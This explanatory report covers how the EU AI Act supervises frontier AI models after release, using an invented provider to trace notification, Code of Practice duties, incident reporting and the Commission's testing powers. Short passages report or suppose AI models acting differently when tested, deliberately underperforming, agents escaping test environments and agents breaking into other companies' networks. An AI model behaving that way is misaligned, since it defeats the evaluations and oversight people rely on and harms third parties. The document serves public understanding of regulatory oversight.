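# Supervising Frontier AI Models After Release Under the EU AI Act

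## What does it mean to supervise AI models without approving them first?

The EU AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. One chapter covers the large models on which other companies build such products, including those behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

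A company can release one of these models in the EU without anyone's permission. It must carry out certain duties, several of them before release, and if the model is among the most capable, it must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can then examine what the company did, request corrections and impose fines. This is called ex post, or after-the-fact, supervision. The alternative is pre-deployment approval, or licensing, which keeps a model off the market until an authority approves it.

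### Models, providers and release

The Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream products. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's *General FAQ* offers a rule of thumb. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. However, a large model may fall outside the definition if it does only one thing, and a smaller model may fall inside it if it is versatile.

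The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Article 2, shown with the latest changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers based outside the EU, including the American and Chinese developers of most leading models. A firm that adapts someone else's model does not usually become a provider. On the Commission's interpretation, it does so only when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

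A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business. The Commission counts access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model over the internet), a download, a cloud service, or an app with the model inside. It also counts a model used only by the company's own staff if they use it in processes that are essential to a product or service for customers, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. Otherwise, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. It is uncertain how far these readings will hold, because the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

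### The 10^25 threshold

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Models with systemic risk are subject to stricter duties, with no open-source exemption. Systemic risk is, in short, the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that this harm could spread through the products that contain them. The examples in the European Commission's notice of 3 August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

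Under Article 51, in the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It also does if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. In an earlier set of questions and answers, the Commission mentioned a model's evaluation results, number of users, scalability and access to tools as criteria.

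The definition of high-impact capabilities is awkward because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, which keep changing. The law gives providers a firmer test by presuming that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That threshold is a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about twelve days at full speed to reach it, and real training runs fall short of full speed.

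Computation has an advantage as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but can test capabilities only once the model exists. The timing of the notification depends on this, since a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will.

A presumption is an assumption that the other side may try to disprove. In its notification, the provider may argue that the model does not match the most advanced models, despite the computation used to train it, and so poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the additional duties end once it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so arguing does not delay them. The Commission decides only how to classify the model, and the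 procedure does not stop the provider from releasing it in the meantime.

The 10^25 threshold will become a worse measure of capability over time. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, so a dangerous model may one day fall below it. A model that barely crosses it may also be far less capable than the strongest models, which keep moving further above it. The Commission can deal with individual cases by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or by accepting a provider's argument that a model above it does not. Article 51(3) also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period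 by another three. The act can take effect sooner only if both confirm that they will not object. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

### A duty before release and a decision before release

Under the Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model decides whether to release it and does not need an official's approval. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it, and protect it against theft. Much of this work has to happen before release to be useful, but the provider judges the results. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how a provider can do this work.

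Approval before release and supervision without it differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the EU until the Commission, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, or a national authority has authorised it based on evidence the company supplies. The provider of a systemic-risk model, by contrast, notifies the regulator, completes its own assessment and can release the model even if the regulator has not looked at the file. Delay by a medicines regulator therefore hurts the company and patients waiting for a treatment that works, while delay by an AI regulator exposes people to the risk of harm from a badly tested model.

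High-risk AI systems, the most heavily regulated products that the Act permits, fall in between. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Before such a system goes on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases this comes close to approval, because an independent, officially accredited organisation called a "notified body" must carry out the assessment. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, explain that outside regulated products such as medical devices, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, so the maker of a CV-sorting tool assesses its own compliance.

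Models undergo no conformity assessment, not even one by the provider, because the legal term covers only high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, if a company builds a high-risk system on its own model and that system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is now responsible for having a notified body test it before it reaches the market. The Commission could therefore have a say over an emotion-recognition tool before release, but it has no equivalent say over the underlying model, which may also power many other products.

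### Who supervises, and since when

The Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office, which has no separate legal identity under the Act. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy regulator, covers the systems that those institutions use. The AI Office also supervises many systems whose maker developed the underlying model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines. So the AI Office generally supervises a chatbot from the company that trained the model. A national authority generally supervises a travel agency's booking assistant that runs on another company's model, although the AI Office still supervises the model's provider.

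The duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The original *Article 113* applied the chapter on models a year before the Act's general date, but not the article on fines. The powers to investigate are in a different chapter, which applied only from the general date. According to the law firm WSGR (Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati), the AI Office spent the year between supporting providers, receiving information from them and discussing technical compliance with them. It had also promised to assume good faith if companies that signed the Code of Practice did not fulfil every commitment at once. One stated aim of its cooperation with signatories was to get models onto the EU market without delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, request corrections and impose fines.

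Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while models released on or after that date must comply from release. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but it did not change model providers' duties or deadlines. For now, the model rules apply without any official check before release, and the high-risk rules, which include conformity assessments, are still more than a year away.

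When enforcement started, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If she is right, it matters a great deal whether checks after release can prevent harm or only respond to it. The prospect of a fine may make a provider more careful before it releases a model, and a provider that runs a model on its own servers can still change it after release. But some harm may occur within days, or come from copies of a model that nobody can recall.

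## What must a provider do before releasing a model?

A provider does most of its work in the months before anyone outside the company can use the model. Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company in Toronto, plans to train its first model above the 10^25 threshold, Larkfield 4, and release it in the EU on Tuesday 1 June 2027. Larkfield has signed the Code of Practice, which supplies most of the exact deadlines because the Act contains few. The dates below are based on the rules as of October 2026 and ignore public holidays.

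### Notification

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission. That period can begin before training does, according to the European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025). Developers reserve computing power in advance, so they should estimate the total they will use before the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. If Larkfield's engineers finish their estimate on 11 January 2027 and it comes to 6.2 × 10^25 operations, the company must notify the Commission by 25 January, even if training doesn't start until February.

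The short notification gives the estimated computation to two significant figures and describes how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. It contains no safety results, because there is no model to test yet. If the estimate had been below the threshold, Larkfield would have had to keep tracking the total during and after training, and submit a notification if the total was going to cross it.

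The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model. On this reading, an improved Larkfield 4 built on the same run would not be a new model or need a new notification. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model.

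Larkfield may also argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the category, but the burden of proof is on the company. It can submit benchmark scores, either measured or forecast from smaller models, along with details such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the tools it will use. Early notification makes this harder, since a company that notifies in January has to predict how its model will perform in May. The company cannot use its safeguards as an argument because, in the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards against systemic risks still poses those risks.

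Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again. The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page sets no deadline for either decision. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the Code urged the Commission to set up a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting classification. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years.

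### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Larkfield 4 is both a general-purpose model and a systemic-risk model, so two sets of duties apply. Article 53 covers all general-purpose models. Larkfield must write technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and keep it up to date. It hands over this documentation only if the AI Office requests it. Without waiting for a request, it must also give companies that want to build products on the model a separate set of documents on matters such as intended tasks, acceptable use and technical requirements.

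The same article requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect notices from rights holders who refuse to let others use their work. Larkfield must also publish a summary of its training content and, because it is Canadian, appoint a representative in the EU before release. Oliver and Bommasani, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's Transparency chapter, supplied a standard form for the documentation. The form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model.

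Article 55 adds stricter duties to test the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. The European Commission specifies in its guidance that the tests must use standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and that the protection must cover the physical infrastructure the model runs on. Larkfield must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.

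These broad duties do not specify how many tests a company must run, what score is too dangerous or how many days can pass before a delay is "undue". The Code of Practice gives some of these details.

### The safety framework

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns Article 55 into commitments that a company can follow. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. However, the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

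A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for finding, measuring and reducing systemic risks across its models. In the framework, the company must describe the levels of risk it recognises, the safeguards it will add at each level and the people responsible. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and say whether outsiders, including governments, influence its release decisions.

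The company must confirm the framework, meaning that it completes its internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If Larkfield notifies on 25 January, these deadlines fall on 22 February and 18 May, so it must confirm by 22 February. It must then give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework within five business days, so by 1 March at the latest.

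Larkfield thus has to commit to its criteria while the model is still training, before it sees results that could tempt it to lower them. The protection is limited because the company can revise the framework later. It must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It must also reassess the framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or the company is not following it.

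### Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

The Code requires Larkfield to examine four named risks, ranging from biological attacks to loss of control, and to look for others. The Commission gives the same four as examples of systemic risk. For each of the four, Larkfield itself sets measurable tiers based on what the model can do. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide someone without laboratory training through a step that normally requires an expert.

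Larkfield then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its tiers. It must leave a safety margin, because tests may understate what the model can do, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable under Larkfield's own criteria, the Code bars it from proceeding until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. Signatories therefore accept a rule against releasing a dangerous model, but they decide for themselves whether the rule applies to their model.

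There are reasons to leave the decision with the developer, which has the model, the training records and the engineers, and can begin testing long before release. But it also has an incentive to release quickly, to earn money and keep up with competitors. In October 2026, Virkkunen warned that global competition was so fierce that companies might release products they had not tested enough, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report.

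The Code is meant to give the people who oversee risk some independence from those who develop models. One way for a provider to comply is to make a senior executive who does not run research or product development responsible for monitoring risk, and a board committee responsible for oversight. This may help an employee with doubts to be heard, but the executive and the committee are still part of the company.

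### Independent external evaluators

The Code's main check from outside the company is external evaluation. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience evaluating models, protect information properly and agree to keep commercial secrets. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and the company must not control their conclusions.

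Evaluators also need enough access and time. Depending on the risk, they may need the model's written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible, so that they can measure what the model can do as well as what it does with its usual safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. To finish by 1 June, Larkfield's evaluators would have to start by 4 May, or earlier if their findings are to shape the decision.

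The Future of Life Institute's copy of Appendix 3.5 contains two exceptions. One covers a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Larkfield would have to open that call by 6 April to leave time for a full round of testing. If nobody suitable replied, it could go ahead without an external evaluation.

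The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company compares the new model with a reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have been through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report received by the AI Office. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

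The exception saves companies from repeating expensive tests on a smaller or cheaper version of a model they have already examined. A new model that clearly exceeds its predecessors should not qualify. It is less clear whether frequent small upgrades do, because each may differ only slightly from the last, and the criteria do not expressly prevent a company from using one exempted model as the reference for the next, provided that it meets the other conditions. To limit this risk, the Code relies on the company to apply a safety margin and to check that there is no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

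Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the Commission had sent companies with the most advanced models guidance on how external evaluation should be done, along with requests for information. According to TVN24, she explained that the models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and took expertise and enough time. The TVN24 report does not describe the guidance, so it is unclear whether the guidance narrows the two exceptions.

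### The Model Report

Larkfield must give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time it releases the model on 1 June. The report must justify in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe who decided to release the model and how, including any influence external evaluators had.

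The supporting evidence is extensive:

- a description of the model, how Larkfield trained it, how it expects people to use it and how it is meant to behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation);
- the results of all evaluations relevant to the risks, how Larkfield ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
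- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and a description of the safeguards and their limits;
- the security measures, and the kinds of attacker they are designed to stop;
- available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why there was no external evaluation;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a much more efficient training method.

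Every signatory must plan for at least an attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. The company sends the report to the European regulator without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require some. An American provider could therefore have legal grounds to withhold a passage.

Larkfield can ask for more time, which the Code allows "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, in this case by 22 June, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains only the reasons for release and any changes in the wider risk picture. The test results, samples, description of safeguards and external evaluators' reports can follow three weeks after the public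 has started using the model.

The public may see only a summary of the framework and the Model Report. Signatories publish one only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

### Release day

A company does not have to wait for a response to its notification or Model Report before releasing a model. Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission, but the Commission has to reply only to accept or reject any arguments against classification, and the company need not wait for that decision. The Code requires the company to submit the Model Report by release and sets no period for the AI Office to read it first.

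In the example, eighteen weeks pass between notification and release only because training and testing take that long. If a company discovered in the final days of work that its model had crossed the threshold, the interval could be very short. A signatory would still need to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive the framework within five business days of confirmation, so it would have the document for about a week before release. The framework describes the company's procedures rather than the finished model, and the Commission does not have to approve it.

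The AI Office can use the months after notification to ask questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice for assessing compliance, and expects to continue or intensify them. A cautious company might well delay a release if the AI Office's experts objected in such a meeting, although it has no legal duty to wait for one.

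By 1 June the AI Office could have a lot of information about Larkfield 4, but it would have to accept much of it without verification.

| Subject | What the AI Office can know | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The estimate and the method behind it | The records from which Larkfield calculated it |
| Decision to release | The company's criteria, reasons and decision process | That managers followed the process they describe |
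| Testing | Results and random samples, unless Larkfield uses the 15-day delay | That the tests brought out the model's full abilities and that no unfavourable result is missing |
| External evaluation | The evaluators' reports, where confidentiality allows | That they had enough time and access |
| Safeguards | What they are and their known limits | That they will withstand determined misuse |
| Security | The measures and the attackers they target | That the measures work in practice |
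| Incidents | Reports the company has filed | That it noticed and reported every one |

The company does not know some of these things either. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, or deliberately underperform. The Code requires evaluators to use methods that reduce this risk, but they cannot be sure they have removed it. The AI Office can try the public version of Larkfield 4 on release day, but that version has its safeguards switched on, and a few hours of use would not reproduce months of testing.

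### Updates and incidents after release

Larkfield must update the Model Report after release if there are reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, a new way of using the model, or a better test that reveals more capability. It must normally finish the update within a reasonable time, which the Code does not define in days.

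If a deliberate change, such as giving the model access to new tools, undermines the original case, the company must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available. The AI Office gets the update within five business days of the company's internal approval, so it may learn the details after users have the new version. The 15-business-day extension is also available for updates, on the same conditions.

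If Larkfield 4 is among the company's most capable models on the market, a new report is due at least every six months, so by 1 December 2027. Larkfield can skip it if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it among the company's most capable within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

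The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much shorter. Each starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and applies even if the company only thinks it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | Initial report, at the latest |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights (its parameters) | 5 days |
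| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code allows exceptions in exceptional circumstances. A death has a longer deadline than a cyberattack, so the order is not based on severity alone. One plausible reason is that the harm from a power grid attack or a stolen model can keep spreading while officials wait, whereas establishing whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death often takes time.

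The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company has done. An analysis of the underlying cause can come later. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

A provider may also need to report incidents that happen before release, because the Code covers a model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. If Larkfield 4 broke into another company's network during testing in April, its provider would probably be expected to report the incident within five days under the Code. The provider might still be able to dispute that it had a legal duty to report, because the Act exempts testing before release.

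### Signatories and everyone else

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in early August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, with no explanation for the difference. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and the Commission notes that new ones may not appear on the list immediately.

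Most of the providers concerned have signed the code of practice, according to the Commission, but the exceptions include companies whose models people use worldwide. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. It is still absent from the list of signatories, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

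Companies that sign the Code have an advantage in supervision, because the Commission concentrates on whether they follow it. A company that has not signed must report to the AI Office which measures it uses and explain why they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing these measures with those in the Code. Companies that have not signed may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

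If Larkfield had not signed the Code, it would still have had to notify by 25 January and to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but the Code's deadlines would not have applied. The Act does not require the Model Report that signatories deliver, so on release day the AI Office could have had only a computation estimate, the company's account of its compliance measures and any other information it had requested and received.

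## How does the Commission get information and test a model?

On the day Larkfield 4 comes out, the AI Office has a file that the company wrote about itself. To check the file, the Office can talk to the company, hear from outsiders, demand documents and finally test the model.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office prefers to start with a technical compliance dialogue, an informal exchange with a provider about how the provider meets its duties. The European Commission may use its formal powers where these dialogues are "not sufficient".

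Informal contact lets Larkfield's engineers explain an odd test result in an afternoon, and lets the AI Office point out a weak test while there is still time to repeat it. But the company chooses what to show. The Act's fine for misleading answers covers replies to formal requests, so a vague or selective account in a meeting carries much less legal risk.

Companies that stay out of the informal dialogues can still receive formal requests for information. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, some of the first formal requests, in August 2026, went to more than 30 companies that had neither joined the dialogues nor published a summary of their training data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had sent formal requests to the two companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

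The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a formal request or asks for access to a model. When the dialogue precedes a request for access, it can cover the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

A dialogue can reveal only what the provider knows and is willing to share, so Article 89 gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, the right to complain. Suppose a company sells laboratory software built on Larkfield 4 and finds that the model readily answers dangerous questions that it should refuse, according to Larkfield's documentation. The company can report this to the AI Office as a possible breach of the Act. The complaint does not prove that Larkfield is at fault, but Mondaq's briefing notes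 that a well-supported one can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

In August 2026 the European Commission set up a channel for these complaints and a separate whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. It promised to treat the information confidentially. It also opened a general complaint tool for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A member of the public can use it to report a chatbot, but the announcement describes no equivalent for someone who finds a fault in the underlying model.

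Whistleblowers could be especially useful because they may know things that a Model Report leaves out. An employee might have seen a manager drop an unfavourable test or overrule a colleague who objected to the release.

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to. To get information from a provider, the panel must send the Commission a substantiated request. Under the panel's rules, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, the AI Office assesses whether to pass the request on to the provider. The panel therefore depends on the AI Office for anything the provider has not published.

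The panel also gives less formal advice. Virkkunen convened it on 9 October 2026, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office had followed the panel's advice in sending requests for information.

Providers' serious-incident reports should be the most direct source of warnings, but they have left gaps. In November 2026, Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

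### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to hand over the documentation it must keep under Articles 53 and 55, along with any other information necessary to assess whether it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission chooses the deadline, as the article sets no minimum or maximum. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

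With such a request, the AI Office could ask Larkfield for much more than its Model Report, including the records of every biological test the company ran (even those it abandoned), the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and the contract governing the external evaluators' access. These records would help the Office check whether the report left anything out.

The Commission has long used two kinds of information request in EU competition cases. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. A request by decision is binding, so the Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete answer or for not answering, and the company can challenge the decision in court. Mondaq's briefing describes two similar kinds of request in the AI Act's rules for AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

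For models, Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the provider to supply the information requested. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August 2026, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the first requests to model providers were titled "Simple request for information", according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company might argue that answering is voluntary because that label means so elsewhere in EU law, though the wording of Article 91 and Virkkunen's statement both suggest otherwise.

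Testing the argument would be a considerable risk for a provider. If it intentionally or negligently ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access. In the Act, that lower maximum applies to misleading a national authority or a notified body, so the 3% maximum is the better guide for model providers.

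Fining a model provider does not get the Commission the missing documents, and the Commission has no power under Articles 91 or 92 to search the provider's offices or make its staff sit for interviews. It has both powers over the AI systems it supervises, so in principle officials could inspect a company's premises because of its chatbot but have to rely on written requests about the model inside it.

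Article 91 also applies only to the provider. External evaluators, the cloud company that hosts the model and the victim of an incident may have important evidence, but the Commission would need their cooperation or a different legal power to get it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's records were an obvious source of evidence, but Article 91 did not cover them.

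The Act's exemption for testing may also lead companies to dispute whether the Commission can ask about incidents that happen before a model's release. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, argued that the law can apply from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Four members of the European Parliament read the exemption more broadly and warned that it leaves Europeans unprotected.

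The Commission may have another argument if the company also has a systemic-risk model on the market. Article 55 requires the provider to assess risks from developing such a model, so officials could ask about testing practices. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports a similar view from Bloomberg's sources, who suggested that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be harder to make against a company that had not yet released its first large model.

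### Must the Commission ask before it tests?

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds, either of which is enough. The AI Office may test a model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

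The first ground does require the Commission to seek information before it evaluates a model, because it can hardly call information insufficient before it has tried to get any. A provider might even argue that the Commission must first have sent a formal request, and that documents handed over in an informal dialogue do not count. The first ground is the only one available for a general-purpose model without systemic risk.

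The second ground has no such condition. If the AI Office has reason to investigate whether Larkfield 4 could help someone make a biological weapon, it can request access after consulting the Board, without having sent any questions first. It does not need an alert either, since the words "in particular" make the alert only an example. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) confirms that the Office does not have to open formal proceedings first. The regulation was adopted two weeks before enforcement began and contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines.

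Some descriptions make the law sound more rigid than it is. Christoph presents the powers as steps that escalate in sequence, and mentions the panel's alert as the alternative to insufficient information. In practice, though, the Commission seems to follow the steps. Virkkunen told journalists in November 2026 that the first actions are "always" requests for information.

The Commission has good reasons for its habit of asking for information first. Documents take less work to examine than a model, and they help officials decide what to test. EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a company could object to a demand for its source code if a few answers would have been enough. But the Commission can skip this step in an emergency, and a provider of a systemic-risk model cannot count on receiving a questionnaire first.

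### What access the Commission can demand

To test a model beyond its public version, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal. Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, it must also specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. The table shows the kinds of access listed in that article, with an example of how testers might use each.

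| Access | What testers might do with it |
|---|---|
| An API | Give the model thousands of tasks automatically and record the results |
| Model weights | Run the model on separate computers and retrain it, to see what it can do without its safeguards |
| Source code | Check how the software that trains, filters or monitors the model works |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the machines that run the model and how well they resist theft |
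| System state during use | Look at or change what the model is working with partway through a task |
| Internal access, including every level that employees have | Use versions and tools that customers never see |

Employee-level access matters most where a provider's staff can use a version of the model that refuses fewer requests than the public one. If Larkfield's biologists tested such a version before release, the Commission can ask for the same one. Officials could then repeat the company's tests and compare the scores, which they cannot do with the public model.

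Under the regulation, the decision can also set minimum speeds and volumes, because an evaluation of an AI agent may involve thousands of long attempts, and a slow connection could stretch it from days to months. More generally, the provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the provider could read the questions, work out what the officials were worried about, and train the model to do better on those questions without making it safer in general. Some questions may also be sensitive, for instance if they draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The Commission can do this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. That limit is sensible, because a provider without logs would find it harder to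 notice an intruder using the same access.

All access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify obtaining a model's weights to check a copyright policy, but it would have a much better case if it were assessing what someone could do with a stolen copy. Holding the weights would also make the Commission a target for theft, unless it examined them on the provider's own machines.

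### Who carries out the tests

AI Office staff can run an evaluation themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. Under Article 4 of the implementing regulation, the Commission finds experts through a public call with published selection criteria. It may turn the results into a standing list and later pick experts from it without another selection procedure. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy expertise under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

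The standing list and direct appointments save time. If worrying evidence about Larkfield 4 emerged, the Commission could approach a panel member the same week, whereas a new call would require it to publish criteria, wait for applications and compare them. Direct appointment suits a narrow question that one or two specialists can answer. A large evaluation also needs engineers and computing power, which a panel of individual academics may not be able to supply.

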